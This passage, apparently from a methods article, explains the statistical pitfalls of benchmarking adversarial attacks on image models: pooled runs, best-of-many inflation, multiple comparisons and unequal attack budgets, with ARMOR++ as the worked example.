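$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. When ρ is 1, as for an attack with no random choices, three runs on 1,000 images are still worth 1,000. In Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiment, the image accounted for about 72% of the variation. With ρ = 0.72, the 3,000 trials would be worth about 1,230 images.

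Pooling runs can also make an unclear difference look convincing. In the right-hand column of the table above, 215 images favoured one attack and 185 the other, which gives a McNemar's z of 1.5. If three runs produced identical outcomes, pooling them would triple these counts to 645 and 555 and raise z to 2.6. The apparent probability of getting such a lead by luck would fall from 13% to 1%, although the extra runs added no information.

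### Choosing the best of many

The more attacks a benchmark includes, the more luck can inflate the highest score. Suppose 100 attacks all have a true success rate of 55%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 1,000 images. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.57 percentage points, and the highest of 100 independent results will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The winner would score about 59%, even though it is no better than the others. With ten attacks, the highest score would average about 57.4%.

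When all the attacks are tested on the same images, shared luck raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect which attack comes first. The top attack's expected lead over the average then depends on how many images a typical pair of attacks disagrees on, with one succeeding and the other failing. The best of 100 equally strong attacks would lead the average by about 1.6 points if typical pairs disagree on 80 of 1,000 images, and by about 3.5 points if they disagree on 400.

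In practice some attacks really are better, and if one is far ahead, its score is hardly inflated. The inflation is greatest when several attacks are close together. It also occurs when an author tries many settings of one attack and reports the best. Researchers can remove it by choosing the winner on one set of images and reporting its rate on another. They can't do this when they reuse one public set for years, as they do with the competition images, unless they hold some of it back.

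Testing many pairs of attacks makes a false alarm more likely. If twelve independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. A benchmark with 100 attacks has 4,950 pairs, and if all the attacks were equally good, around 250 of those pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level.

Korgialas and colleagues compare ARMOR++ with twelve other attacks and use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This method sorts the twelve p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, until one fails. All twelve comparisons pass. The closest comparison, with ARMOR, would also have passed the strictest threshold, 0.0042. The correction covers only these twelve tests, all on one target and one set of images.

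A difference that passes these checks can still come from an unfair comparison. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that don't require access to the target's internals. They found that some papers gave their own attack more information or access than the earlier attacks they compared it with. Giving an earlier attack the same access could overturn the newer paper's claim. They also object to comparing transfer attacks after an equal number of steps, because some attacks take much less time per step and succeed more often when they can use the time saved.

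ARMOR++ evaluates its source detectors about 13,400 times per image, compared with 9,500 for ARMOR and 300 for MI-FGSM. It also uses three source detectors, while ARMOR uses two. When Korgialas and colleagues removed the third, the success rate fell from 44.3% to 42.1%, so almost half of the 4.7-point lead over ARMOR may come from the extra detector. But that drop is within the margin of error, and they didn't run a paired test on it.
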